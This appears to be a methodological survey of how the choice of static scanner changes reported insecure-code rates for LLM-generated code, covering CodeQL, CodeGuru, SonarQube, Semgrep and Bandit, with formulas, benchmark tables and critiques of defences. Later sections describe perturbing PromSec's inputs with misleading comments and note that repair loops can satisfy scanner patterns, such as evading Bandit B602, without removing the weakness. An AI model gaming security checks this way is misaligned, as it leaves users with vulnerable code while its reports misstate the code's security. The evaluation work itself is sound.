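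Whether the models' programs or the human programs had higher odds of an error depended on the method. With the sanitizers, the models' programs had about twice the odds of the human programs, after adjusting for how many tests each program passed (odds ratio 2.15, 95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). The models' programs had lower odds with ESBMC (0.75, 0.61 to 0.92) and with Cppcheck after adjusting for program length (0.68, 0.57 to 0.81). The sanitizer result is the strongest evidence of actual errors, because the sanitizers detected each error while the program was running. But it applies only to short contest solutions and to errors that the public tests could trigger.

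## SonarQube, CodeGuru and other commercial scanners

Researchers have used commercial scanners from Amazon and SonarSource as oracles for generated code. The most direct comparison of a commercial scanner with CodeQL is in an appendix to *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a model to write safer code.

### CodeGuru and CodeQL on the same answers

CodeGuru is a scanner from Amazon Web Services. Liu and colleagues used version 0.2.4 of its command-line tool, which has 131 documented detectors for Python, and set it to report only findings of medium severity or higher. For the appendix, they ran CodeGuru and CodeQL on answers that four models from 2025 gave to the coding tasks in CyberSecEval, a security benchmark from Meta. In the system prompt for their evaluations, they told the models not to write vulnerable code and warned that static analyzers would check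 their answers.

The first two columns of results below come from the appendix. The last is calculated from the paper's main results, which also used CodeGuru on CyberSecEval's coding tasks.

| Model | CodeQL | CodeGuru | CodeGuru, main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 5.2% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.7% | 0.6% | 27.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 3.7% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.1% | 5.9% | 32.1% |

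In the appendix, CodeQL and CodeGuru put the models in the same order, with Claude Sonnet 4's code flagged most often and Qwen3-235B's least, but the gaps between the models differ. CodeQL flagged Claude Sonnet 4's code nearly twice as often as Qwen3-32B's, while CodeGuru flagged it only 13% more often. CodeQL's results for Qwen3-32B and o4-mini are so close that a few samples could reverse their order.

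A bigger problem is that the main results give insecure-code rates at least five times as high as those in the appendix and rank o4-mini worst of the four models. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. CyberSecEval's tasks cover eight programming languages, so the appendix may have counted flagged Python answers as a share of answers in all languages. If an eighth of the answers were in Python, a rate of 30% among them would become about 4% overall. But that wouldn't explain why the rate for Qwen3-235B is only 0.6% in the appendix.

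The appendix doesn't give the number of samples that both scanners flagged. For Claude Sonnet 4, each scanner flagged so few samples that percent agreement must be at least 88%, even if they never flagged the same one. The Jaccard overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.97.

### Similar rates from different findings

The ten most frequent CWEs for each scanner suggest that the similar rates are partly a coincidence. The table groups CWEs that have the same count and concern the same kind of mistake.

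| CodeQL | Count | CodeGuru | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-563 (unused variable) | 26 | CWE-327 (risky cryptography) | 51 |
| CWE-390 (error detected but ignored) | 16 | CWE-328 (weak hashing) | 49 |
| CWE-327 (risky cryptography) | 10 | CWE-77, CWE-78, CWE-88 (command injection) | 46 each |
| CWE-259, CWE-321, CWE-798 (passwords and keys in the code) | 9 each | CWE-400, CWE-664 (resources not released) | 38 each |
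| CWE-328, CWE-916 (weak hashing) | 8 each | CWE-89 (SQL injection) | 10 |
| "CWE-XXX" (no real number) | 8 | CWE-20 (input validation) | 10 |
| CWE-22 (path traversal) | 5 | CWE-22 (path traversal) | 7 |

CodeQL's two most frequent entries are about code quality. Liu and colleagues don't name the query suite, but these entries suggest that they ran `security-and-quality`, the largest one. They list the quality findings among the detected vulnerabilities, so those findings probably count towards CodeQL's rates too.

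A prompt that the researchers used to create training data lists three CWE numbers for CodeGuru's command injection finding and two for its resource leak finding. Merging the numbers that probably belong to the same rule leaves roughly 70 findings for CodeQL and roughly 160 for CodeGuru. About 42 of CodeQL's are unused variables or ignored errors, and 38 of CodeGuru's are unreleased resources, such as files left open. Without these, CodeQL would have about 30 findings and CodeGuru about 120, so a stricter definition of a security finding would probably make the two rates differ more.

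Command injection accounts for much of the remaining gap. CodeGuru reported it 46 times. It isn't on CodeQL's list, so CodeQL can have reported it at most five times. In the same training prompt, CodeGuru's message about a shell call links to Bandit's documentation for B602, so CodeGuru probably reuses that rule, which flags a shell call even when nothing shows that an outsider controls the command. This part of the comparison may therefore in effect compare Bandit with CodeQL.

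### Two examples of disagreement

Liu and colleagues give an example in which, they argue, CodeQL raised a false alarm and missed a dangerous weakness that CodeGuru found. The task was to write a function that lets a program run only once at a time. This is o4-mini's answer, shortened and with a garbled variable name corrected:

```
1   _instance_lock = None
2
3   def ensure_single_instance(proc_name, args):
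4       global _instance_lock
5       pidfile = f"/tmp/{proc_name}_{h}.pid"
6       fd = open(pidfile, 'a+')
7       try:
8           fcntl.flock(fd, fcntl.LOCK_EX | fcntl.LOCK_NB)
9       except BlockingIOError:
10          return (int(old), cmdline, pidfile)
11      fd.write(str(os.getpid()))
12      _instance_lock = fd
13      return (os.getpid(), cmdline, pidfile)
```

CodeQL reported an unused variable on line 1 (CWE-563). CodeGuru reported uncontrolled resource consumption on line 6 (CWE-400) because the program opens a file and never closes it.

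But the program has to keep the file open. Line 8 locks the file so that a second copy of the program can't start, and closing the file would release the lock. CodeQL is right that nothing reads the global variable on line 12, but storing the open file there keeps Python from closing it when the function ends. CodeGuru usually advises fixing a resource leak by closing the file in a `with` statement or a `try-finally` block, but doing that here would break the function. The file stays open unnecessarily only if another copy is already running, and even then Python normally closes it when the function returns.

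Neither finding is a serious security problem, but a study that counted every finding would classify this sample as insecure whichever scanner it used. The example doesn't mention the predictable file name in the shared folder `/tmp`, which Bandit's B108 checks for and which is arguably more concerning.

The second example is, according to the researchers, a weakness that CodeQL missed. Claude Sonnet 4 used SHA-1, an old hashing algorithm for which attackers can create two inputs with the same hash. CodeGuru flagged it under CWE-327, and CodeQL reported nothing. But the prompt asked for SHA-1, so CodeGuru would probably flag any answer that followed the instructions. The result is a text key made from a prefix and two hashes. Using SHA-1 may be harmless if the program only uses the key to label stored data, but it would be a weakness if the key protects a password.

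### The case for CodeGuru

Liu and colleagues conclude that CodeGuru matches or exceeds CodeQL's detection performance, finds more critical weaknesses and misses fewer. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a higher flag rate can come from finding more weaknesses or from raising more false alarms, and the appendix has no human labels to separate the two. They reviewed findings by hand but report only two examples, with no estimate of precision or recall.

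The claim about critical weaknesses is based on MITRE's 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous. CodeGuru reported 11 of them and CodeQL reported four. But CWE-77 and CWE-78 are both on the list, so one command injection finding from CodeGuru counts as two critical weaknesses. CodeQL also has rules for others on the list that it didn't report in these answers.

Another result in the paper suggests that CodeGuru misses many known vulnerabilities. To build training data, the researchers collected 8,005 pieces of Python code as they were before a known vulnerability was fixed. CodeGuru confirmed a vulnerability in 1,934 of them (24.2%). Some pieces may have lacked the context CodeGuru needed, and the code came from open-source projects, not from a model. The researchers don't report how many CodeQL would have found, so the result doesn't show which scanner is better.

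The team, from the University of Illinois, also had ties to Amazon. It won the defenders' side of the company's Nova AI Challenge, in which five university teams built coding assistants and five others attacked them. Amazon funded all ten teams. According to *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), an attack succeeded if CodeGuru found a weakness of at least medium severity in the assistant's Python code. Human experts judged only whether the assistant had helped with a malicious request, so CodeGuru's results alone determined which code counted as vulnerable.

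Liu and colleagues acknowledge Amazon's support and say they conducted the research independently. The funding doesn't make their results wrong, but they had a reason to prefer CodeGuru because they had used it to evaluate code when training their own model and had entered a competition that evaluated code with it. A comparison would be more convincing if it came from a team without these ties, used labelled samples and limited CodeQL to its security queries.

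### Bugs, vulnerabilities, hotspots and code smells

SonarQube reports vulnerabilities, security hotspots, bugs and code smells, its term for code that is confusing or hard to maintain. The choice of which categories to count can affect the result as much as the choice of query suite does with CodeQL.

*Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (da Mota, 2026) shows the effect of these categories. In May 2026, da Mota gave the same prompt three times each to Lovable, v0 and Replit, which build whole applications from a description. The prompt asked for a web application for reporting wildlife sightings. SonarQube then scanned the nine results.

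| | Lovable | v0 | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17,081 | 27,583 | 48,411 |
| Code smells | 389 | 249 | 455 |
| Bugs | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security hotspots | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| Code smells per 1,000 lines | 22.77 | 9.03 | 9.40 |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Hotspots per 1,000 lines | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

The zeros are calculated, since code smells and bugs account for all 1,107 issues. The hotspot counts come from a separate column that the paper labels only "Hot."

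The worst service depends on the category. Lovable has the most code smells per line, v0 the most bugs by a small margin, and Replit the most hotspots. Da Mota set out to compare code quality, not security, but a security study that counted only vulnerabilities in the same scans would report that none of the nine applications was insecure. If it also counted hotspots, it would find between 33% and 100% of them insecure. The exact figure is unknown because each of the three services has at least one hotspot, but da Mota doesn't give counts for individual applications.

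Selecting findings by severity or CWE number wouldn't solve this. SonarQube rated about 1% of the issues in Lovable's and v0's code as critical, and all of those were code smells or bugs. Some issues also carried a CWE tag without being vulnerabilities, because the CWE catalogue includes entries for poor-quality code, such as the unused variables that CodeQL reports.

The edition of SonarQube also matters, because only the paid ones have included taint analysis. Da Mota doesn't name the edition when describing the method. If it was a free one, a finding of zero vulnerabilities would be weak evidence that the applications were secure. Da Mota also points to CVE-2025-48757, a vulnerability that exposed user data in more than 170 other applications built with Lovable.

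### CodeQL and SonarQube in CodeGuard+

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the CodeGuard+ benchmark and the method of steering models whose output Dai and colleagues examined. The benchmark has 91 prompts in Python, C and C++, covering 34 CWE entries, with 31 prompts adapted from Pearce and colleagues and 60 from SecurityEval. The researchers judge security with CodeQL and SonarSource's scanner, and use unit tests to check whether each program works correctly.

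The main score, secure-pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k programs passes both the security check and the unit tests. If a model writes n programs for a prompt and s of them pass both, the score for that prompt is:

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With k = 1, the score for a prompt is s ÷ n. The benchmark's score is the average over all prompts.

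Secure-pass@1, the share of programs that pass the unit tests and have no security findings, depends on how a study combines its scanners. Suppose a model writes ten programs and six pass the unit tests. Of those six, CodeQL reports nothing in five, SonarQube reports nothing in four, and both report nothing in three. Secure-pass@1 would be 50% with CodeQL alone, 40% with SonarQube alone, 30% if a program had to pass both scanners, and 60% if passing either were enough. Because secure-pass@1 uses a single security verdict for each program, measuring how often the scanners disagree requires separate results from each scanner on the same programs.

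The unit tests do remove samples that are clean only because they do nothing, such as one where a model trained with SVEN wrote only comments. Requiring working code greatly reduced SVEN's measured benefit for CodeGen-2.7B, an older open model. SVEN raised the previous measure, the share of secure programs among those that were unique and compiled, from about 54% to 72%, but it raised secure-pass@1 only from 26% to 29%.

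CodeGuard+ is still in use. Sun and colleagues tested their method on it in 2026, although their main security scores come from CodeQL alone.

### Rates published by vendors

The comparisons of CodeGuru with CodeQL, and of Snyk Code with CodeQL on C and C++, don't show what Veracode or Checkmarx would flag in the same samples. The insecure-code rates vendors report from their own scanners don't show this either, because vendors may test different models on different tasks, and their rates could then differ even if their scanners were identical.

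## How the reported insecure-code rate changes with the scanner

When two scanners check the same samples, any difference in the insecure-code rates they report comes from the scanners, and a formula gives the size of that difference.

### From scanner errors to a reported rate

A scanner flags some of the insecure samples (its recall) and, by mistake, some of the secure ones. Its specificity is the share of secure samples it leaves unflagged, so it wrongly flags a share of 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives the rate that a study reports:

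reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The true rate is the share of samples that really are insecure. It was 39% for the GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari had people label. The published recall and precision imply that CodeQL raised false alarms on 6.5% of all samples. Secure samples make up 61% of the total, so CodeQL wrongly flagged 6.5 ÷ 61 = 11% of them, and its specificity is about 0.89. The same calculation gives Semgrep a specificity of about 0.68. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

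| | Insecure samples flagged | Secure samples flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.34 × 39% = 13.3% | 0.11 × 61% = 6.7% | 20% |
| Semgrep | 0.54 × 39% = 21.1% | 0.32 × 61% = 19.5% | 41% |

The published flag rates were 20% and 40%, so the figures fit together apart from rounding.

Semgrep's rate is close to the true 39% only because its missed weaknesses and false alarms nearly cancel out. If Semgrep's developers removed most of its false alarms, raising its specificity to CodeQL's 0.89, the scanner would classify code more accurately, but its reported rate would fall to 28%, much further from the true rate.

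The errors also cancel only at one true rate. If recall and specificity stayed the same while the code changed, the two scanners would report these rates:

| True rate | CodeQL reports | Semgrep reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 32% |
| 10% | 13% | 34% |
| 20% | 16% | 36% |
| 39% | 20% | 41% |
| 60% | 25% | 45% |
| 100% | 34% | 54% |

Semgrep's reported rate would match the true rate if about 41% of the samples were insecure, and CodeQL's would match if about 14% were. A reported rate of 34% would correspond to a true rate of 100% with CodeQL and 10% with Semgrep.

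In practice, recall and specificity change with the code and the labels. Semgrep wrongly flagged 32% of the secure programs here, but about 7% of those in the experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues. The table therefore shows how the formula behaves, but it is not suitable for correcting the results of another study.

Dai and colleagues' manual check of Mistral-7B's code shows how much the reported rates can differ. It covered CodeQL, Bandit, Bearer and two language models asked to find vulnerabilities. The paper gives a sample size of 44, but its counts add up to 42, of which 21 were insecure.

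| Oracle | Insecure samples flagged, of 21 | Secure samples flagged, of 21 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 12% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 | 100% |

The true insecure-code rate was 50%, but the reported rates ranged from 5% to 100%. Llama 3.3 has perfect recall but is useless for judging whether code is secure, because it would flag any code as insecure.

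### Level, ranking and benefit

Researchers use insecure-code rates to say how much of a model's code is insecure, which of several models writes the safest code, or how much a prompt or defence helps. An oracle that is badly wrong about the first can still be right about the other two. If its recall and specificity are the same for two models, subtracting one model's reported rate from the other's gives:

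difference in reported rates = (recall + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

As long as recall and specificity add up to more than 1, the model with more insecure code also has the higher reported rate. Any two scanners that meet these conditions would rank the models in the same order, even if one reported 20% and the other 40% for the same model.

The multiplier is small for real scanners, though. It is 0.23 for CodeQL and 0.22 for Semgrep on the GPT-4o programs, and between 0 and 0.14 for the five oracles in the manual check. With a multiplier of 0.23, a true difference of ten percentage points between two models shrinks to 2.3 points in the reported rates. At reported rates near 20%, a study would need about 2,400 independent samples per model for that smaller difference to equal twice its standard error. Two scanners can therefore rank models differently by chance alone.

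Equal error rates are also a strong assumption, because models make different mistakes and scanners differ in which mistakes they catch. Suppose two models each write 100 programs. Model A writes 10 with command injection and 20 with cross-site scripting, while model B writes 20 with command injection and none with cross-site scripting. Scanner 1 finds every command injection and no cross-site scripting. Scanner 2 finds half of each. Neither scanner raises false alarms.

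| | True rate | Scanner 1 reports | Scanner 2 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Scanner 1 ranks the models in the wrong order even though it never flags a secure program. Its recall differs between the models (0.33 for model A and 1 for model B), so the formula for the difference doesn't apply.

A scanner's measured recall also varies with the model that wrote the code. Cotroneo and colleagues found that CodeQL's recall was 0.26 on GitHub Copilot's programs and 0.54 on ChatGPT's. If half of each system's code were insecure, those recalls and a specificity of about 0.92 would give reported rates of 17% for Copilot and 31% for ChatGPT.

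Scanners have not always agreed on how models rank. In the PurpCode appendix, CodeQL and CodeGuru put four models in the same order. Dai and colleagues scanned code from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for the 1,201 tasks of SecCodePLT+, a security benchmark to which they had added unit tests. CodeQL and Bearer flagged GPT-4o's code less often than GPT-3.5's, by 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points respectively, while Bandit flagged it more often, by 1.0 point. Bandit's difference is about 12 programs, so it may well be chance.

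The benefit of a prompt or defence is usually reported as a percentage reduction, which scanner errors distort more easily than a ranking. Suppose a prompt halves the true rate from 39% to 19.5%. With the error rates above, CodeQL's reported rate would fall from 20.0% to 15.5%, a reduction of 22%, and Semgrep's would fall from 40.6% to 36.3%, a reduction of 11%. Both reductions are smaller than the true 50% because false alarms count towards the reported rate both with and without the prompt. A scanner without false alarms would report the full 50% reduction, whatever its recall, provided that the prompt didn't change that recall.

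A scanner's recall and false alarm rate can easily change with the prompt. If a prompt removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones, the scanner catches a smaller share of the remaining flaws, so the reported rate falls too far and overstates the prompt's benefit. If the prompt makes the model write longer programs with more calls that the scanner might flag, false alarms may increase and hide a real improvement.

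### Prompting techniques scored with Semgrep and CodeQL

Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, scanned the same Python programs with Semgrep and CodeQL. They used 202 prompts from LLMSecEval and SecurityEval and usually collected ten samples per prompt for each prompting technique. The paper reports the share of samples in which both scanners found the target weakness, and the average number of findings of any kind from the two scanners together. It gives no separate rate for either scanner, but the study's repository contains their detailed output.

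| Technique | GPT-4o: both find target | GPT-4o: findings per sample | GPT-3.5: both find target | GPT-3.5: findings per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 7.43% | 1.27 | 5.97% | 0.56 |
| Prefix describing a security-aware developer | 3.27% | 1.09 | 6.44% | 0.52 |
| Request for lines that are "secure for production" | 4.21% | 0.82 | 7.38% | 0.62 |
| RCI on code from the original prompt | 2.62% | 0.40 | 4.50% | 0.49 |
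| RCI on code from the security-aware prefix | 2.33% | 0.43 | 4.65% | 0.45 |
| Request for the target weakness | 18.76% | 1.57 | 10.10% | 0.78 |

RCI, the self-criticism technique, does best on both measures. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* found the same with Bandit and CodeQL, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one scanner. For GPT-4o, the best variant of RCI depends on the measure. RCI combined with the security-aware prefix has the fewest samples with the target weakness, by only about six out of 2,020, while RCI alone has the fewest findings. The same reversal occurs with GPT-4o mini, but for GPT-3.5, three rounds of RCI do best on both measures.

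The choice of measure matters more for techniques that need only one prompt. For GPT-4o, the security-aware prefix reduces the share of samples with the target weakness by 56% but the number of findings by only 14%. The "production" request reduces the share by 43% and the number of findings by 35%. It may reduce findings more because the word "production" leads the model to avoid settings such as debug mode, which scanners flag in small web programs whatever weakness the task targets. For GPT-3.5, the security-aware prefix appears to slightly increase the share of samples with the target weakness and slightly reduce the number of findings.

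These reversals can't be attributed to the difference between Semgrep and CodeQL alone, because the two measures also include different weaknesses, and one counts samples while the other counts findings. Checking whether the same technique is best under each scanner would require the data in the repository.

Bruni and colleagues say their benchmark can compare techniques but shouldn't be used as an absolute measure of security. They rely on an earlier comparison of two models, in which two scanners found far fewer weaknesses than people did but showed a similar relative difference between the models. According to the formula, this should happen when there are few false alarms and recall is similar for both models. Requiring both scanners to find the target weakness reduces false alarms, which makes the 56% reduction more credible than a reduction in Semgrep's rate alone would be.

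The price is a very low level. Both scanners found the target weakness in about 53 of the 2,020 samples that GPT-4o wrote with RCI alone. Even if all 53 were among the 1,080 RCI programs that people later labelled, they would make up 5% of those programs, while the reviewers found the target weakness in 39%. (Firouzi and Ghafari's results imply that both scanners flagged about 15% of the programs, probably because they accepted findings of other types.)

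The reviewers labelled only code written with RCI, so their labels can't show how much RCI helped. The 65% reduction the scanners found may be roughly accurate, or RCI may mostly have removed the mistakes that both scanners detect. Labelling a few hundred programs from the original prompts would help determine which is true.

Bruni and colleagues included a request for deliberately vulnerable code to estimate roughly the highest insecure-code rate that the two scanners could confirm together. Both scanners found the requested weakness in only 19% of GPT-4o's samples. Some of the other samples may not have contained it, since a model can refuse the request or fail at it, but many probably did.

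### Published defences under three scanners

The original evaluations of SVEN, SafeCoder and CodeGuard+ relied mainly on CodeQL. Dai and colleagues reproduced CodeQL's results on the original data, then tested the defences on BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT+, adding Bearer and Bandit as scanners. They also tested PromSec, which scans a model's code, repairs it with a second neural network and turns the repaired code into a better prompt.

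On the new tasks, CodeQL reported nearly 100% secure code for every model, with or without a defence, so no defence could improve that rate by much. The table below gives the share of programs flagged before and after using PromSec, the only one of the four defences that works with commercial models.

| Tasks and model | CodeQL | Bearer | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, GPT-3.5 | 1.0% → 0.9% | 35.5% → 26.8% | 24.6% → 15.4% |
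| BigCodeBench, GPT-4o | 1.0% → 1.0% | 36.1% → 31.4% | 25.2% → 25.5% |
| SecCodePLT+, GPT-3.5 | 1.1% → 1.4% | 26.8% → 27.7% | 18.7% → 19.6% |
| SecCodePLT+, GPT-4o | 0.5% → 0.7% | 24.9% → 22.2% | 19.7% → 16.0% |

In the first row, Bearer and Bandit both show a drop of about nine percentage points. CodeQL had flagged only 11 of the 1,140 programs, so its rate could not have fallen that far. In the second row, PromSec helps according to Bearer but makes no real difference according to Bandit.

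The scanners contradict each other more directly on open models. On SecCodePLT+, Bearer flagged more of DeepSeek-Coder's and Mistral's code after PromSec than before, while Bandit flagged less. For Mistral on BigCodeBench, Bandit's results suggest that SVEN, SafeCoder and CodeGuard+ all made the code less secure, while Bearer's suggest this only for CodeGuard+.

One of Qwen2.5-Coder's answers shows how a scanner can miss the harm that a defence does. The task was to copy data from one Excel file to another. Without a defence, the model read the data with a Python library and wrote it to the new file. With CodeGuard+, it used a shell command:

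```
os.system(f'cp {original_location} {new_location}')
```

Either file name could contain a second command. Both names are parameters of the function, so a taint rule that looks for web input would probably report nothing, and the defence would seem harmless. Under a rule that flags any shell command built from variables, the new code would count as worse. CodeQL reported nothing about the function that runs a backup script, possibly because its inputs are also parameters.

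To avoid depending on one scanner, Dai and colleagues then counted a program as a success only if it passed its unit tests and none of the three scanners flagged it. By this measure, secure-pass@1, PromSec lowered GPT-3.5's score on BigCodeBench from 32.2% to 24.5% and GPT-4o's from 37.7% to 35.6%. SVEN and SafeCoder also lowered the score on most of the open models. CodeGuard+ raised it for CodeLlama and Mistral, but it had an advantage because the researchers chose its constraints from the scanners' findings on the undefended code.

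PromSec scores lower because it breaks more programs, not because the scanners find more problems. With PromSec, the share of GPT-3.5's programs that passed every unit test fell from 50.8% to 31.7%. Among the programs that passed, the share with no findings rose from 63% to 77% for GPT-3.5 and from 62% to 77% for GPT-4o. So the conclusion that the defence doesn't help depends more on the unit tests than on the extra scanners. This comparison is limited because the tasks that PromSec's programs still pass may be easier ones with less opportunity for insecure code.

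Dai and colleagues also devised a score, SAFE, that gives partial credit for programs that pass some of their tests. If a program has no findings and passes a share p of its tests, it scores:

SAFE score = (eᵖ − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

SAFE gives a program 0 if it has any finding. A program without findings scores about 0.38 if it passes half the tests and 1 if it passes all of them. With this partial credit, PromSec's effect on GPT-4o's BigCodeBench score almost disappears (0.479 before, 0.477 after), but GPT-3.5's score still falls from 0.445 to 0.381. A single false alarm reduces a program's score to 0, so SAFE is as sensitive to the choice of scanners as secure-pass@1 is.

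### Defences that change places

A later comparison provides a ranking of three defences under two scanners. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, ran CodeQL and Bandit on Python code from SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec for tasks in the CodeSecEval benchmark. They calculated every rate as a share of the files they expected, including files that the model never produced. Dividing by the files that exist gives these flag rates:

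| Defence | Files produced | Flagged by CodeQL | Flagged by Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 79.4% | 16.5% | 22.9% |
| SafeCoder | 73.4% | 11.9% | 25.6% |
| PromSec | 100% | 1.5% | 19.3% |

PromSec ranks first with both scanners, though 60% of its programs didn't run. SafeCoder ranks above SVEN with CodeQL but below it with Bandit. The difference with Bandit is small and could be chance, especially since the researchers collected ten samples for each prompt and similar answers tend to get the same finding.

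SVEN has a higher published share of secure code than SafeCoder with both scanners because SafeCoder produced fewer files, and a missing file can't count as secure. The scanners' apparent agreement therefore depends on including missing files in the denominator.

These figures are weak evidence of which defence is best in general. SVEN ran on a CodeGen model, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5, so each rate depends on both the defence and its model. The change in the defences' ranking still reflects a difference between the scanners, because both checked the same files.

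### One scanner, 40% and 12%

When two papers report different rates of insecure code, the difference may not come from the scanner. Pearce and colleagues reported that about 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, found weaknesses in 12.1% of the files they studied. Both used CodeQL, although Pearce and colleagues judged some programs by hand.

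Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments crediting ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Amazon CodeWhisperer or Tabnine. They scanned Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files with CodeQL's largest suite and counted findings they could match to a CWE entry. Of 7,117 files, 861 had at least one such finding. ChatGPT had written most of the code.

The biggest difference is probably the choice of tasks. Pearce and colleagues designed each task to provoke a particular weakness. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* notes that this method tends to produce a high proportion of insecure code. The GitHub files did whatever their owners needed, and many probably contained no code where SQL injection or a buffer overflow could occur. People may also have corrected the code before publishing it. The systems, languages and CodeQL versions also differed.

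Schreiber and Tippe's results vary widely by programming language. CodeQL flagged 16.2% of ChatGPT's Python files, 8.7% of its JavaScript files and 2.5% of its TypeScript files. Some of this variation may come from CodeQL's rules rather than the code, because its queries cover 123 CWE entries for Python and 170 for each of the other two languages.

What the researchers count as insecure matters even more. The same scan supports three different rates:

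| A file counts if it has | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Any finding | 46.4% |
| An error or warning | 21.3% |
| A finding matched to a CWE entry | 12.1% |

The first two rates cover 7,696 files because Schreiber and Tippe later excluded files that mentioned the AI tool outside a comment. Counting every finding would have given a higher rate than the 40% for Copilot, even with the same scanner and code.

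Fu, Liang and colleagues used CodeQL and Bandit and found weaknesses in 29.5% of their AI-generated Python files from GitHub, while Schreiber and Tippe used only CodeQL and found them in about 16% of theirs. Adding Bandit may explain part of the gap, but most of the files in the first study came from Copilot and most in the second from ChatGPT. Fu and colleagues also checked the findings by hand, which should have lowered their rate. Running Bandit on Schreiber and Tippe's Python files would show how much the second scanner adds.

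## Benchmarks and repair methods built around one scanner

In most studies, researchers run a scanner only after the model has written its code. Some also use one to choose a benchmark's tasks or to repair the code, and then score the result with the same scanner, which makes the score partly circular.

### Tasks chosen with a scanner

Meta's *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a benchmark built around one scanner, the Insecure Code Detector, which has about 189 rules for 50 CWE entries in eight languages. The researchers ran the detector on open-source code and turned its findings into tasks. In some tasks, the model has to continue from the ten lines before the insecure code. In others, it gets an instruction that a language model wrote from the code. The researchers then ran the same detector on the answers of seven Llama 2, Code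 Llama and GPT models, and it flagged 30% on average.

A weakness can become a task only if the detector has a rule for it, so the 30% covers only mistakes that the rules describe. Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language and calculated that the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. That recall is well above the recall of CodeQL or Semgrep on the GPT-4o programs. The difference is probably due in part to the tasks, which are designed around mistakes that the detector has rules for, so the detector might be less reliable elsewhere.

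*RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, to look for tasks that small models can solve but larger ones tend to solve insecurely. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote Python tasks that combine up to three risky activities, such as running shell commands or parsing XML. A task stayed in only if Ministral 3B, a small model, solved it and at least one scanner flagged the solution from GPT-4o mini, a larger model. If neither scanner flagged that solution, DeepSeek reworded the task up to three times to encourage riskier choices. Of 298 combinations of activities, 101 led to a task in the final set.

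The scanner check dropped only 12 combinations, and only four of the final tasks needed riskier wording. The choice of activities therefore probably did more than this check to fit RiskyPy to these scanners. Missing authorization (CWE-862) never appears among the findings, probably because general rules can't detect it in a standalone script. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may be biased toward what Bandit and Semgrep detect.

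### Code repaired until the findings are gone

The other kind of circularity arises when the same scanner guides a repair and checks the result. Suppose 40 of 100 programs are insecure, and a scanner flags 20 of those along with 10 secure ones. A model then rewrites the 30 flagged programs until the scanner flags none of the 100. If the rewrites remove every weakness in the flagged programs, 20 programs are still insecure. If they only avoid the patterns the scanner matches, all 40 are still insecure.

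A model can keep a shell call from triggering Bandit's rule B602 just by passing the command as a named argument.

Many repair methods are built around one scanner. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists SecureFixAgent, which runs Bandit again after each patch; FRANC, which turns Bandit's messages into repair prompts; and CORE, which discards revisions that fail a CodeQL or SonarQube check. Training can create the same problem. Liu and colleagues used CodeGuru both to train PurpCode and to produce its main results.

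PromSec repairs code until Bandit reports no weaknesses, and the resulting score can be misleading. Tessa and colleagues tried to confuse PromSec by changing its input in nine ways, such as adding comments that recommend insecure practices. Bandit rated 88% of PromSec's programs secure without these changes. Each change raised that share, to 94% with the insecure comments and 98% with useless code inserted into several functions. Tessa and colleagues suggest that the more confusing inputs led to extra rounds of repair, and they suspect that PromSec was satisfying Bandit's patterns without making the code more secure.

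On the CodeSecEval tasks, CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's programs and Bandit flagged 19.3%, but 13.3% of the programs passed both the functional and security tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites this study for the claim that scanners overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. That ratio compares programs without findings to programs that are both secure and working, so broken programs raise it even if they have no vulnerability. Of the 40% of PromSec's programs that ran, a third passed the tests, which is still far below the share that either scanner left unflagged.

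### Semgrep and Bandit against independent tests

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, used scanners to guide models but relied on other oracles to score security. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, from September 2026, on three Python benchmarks:

- BaxBench asks for web applications and attacks them while they run. Lunghi and colleagues used 84 tasks, 28 for each of three web frameworks. An application is insecure if at least one attack succeeds.
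- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, ten for each of 14 types of weakness, according to *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024). A program is insecure if it fails a security test.
- RiskyPy, in a version with 73 tasks, has no security tests. GPT-5.1 judges whether an attacker could exploit the program in the context of its task.

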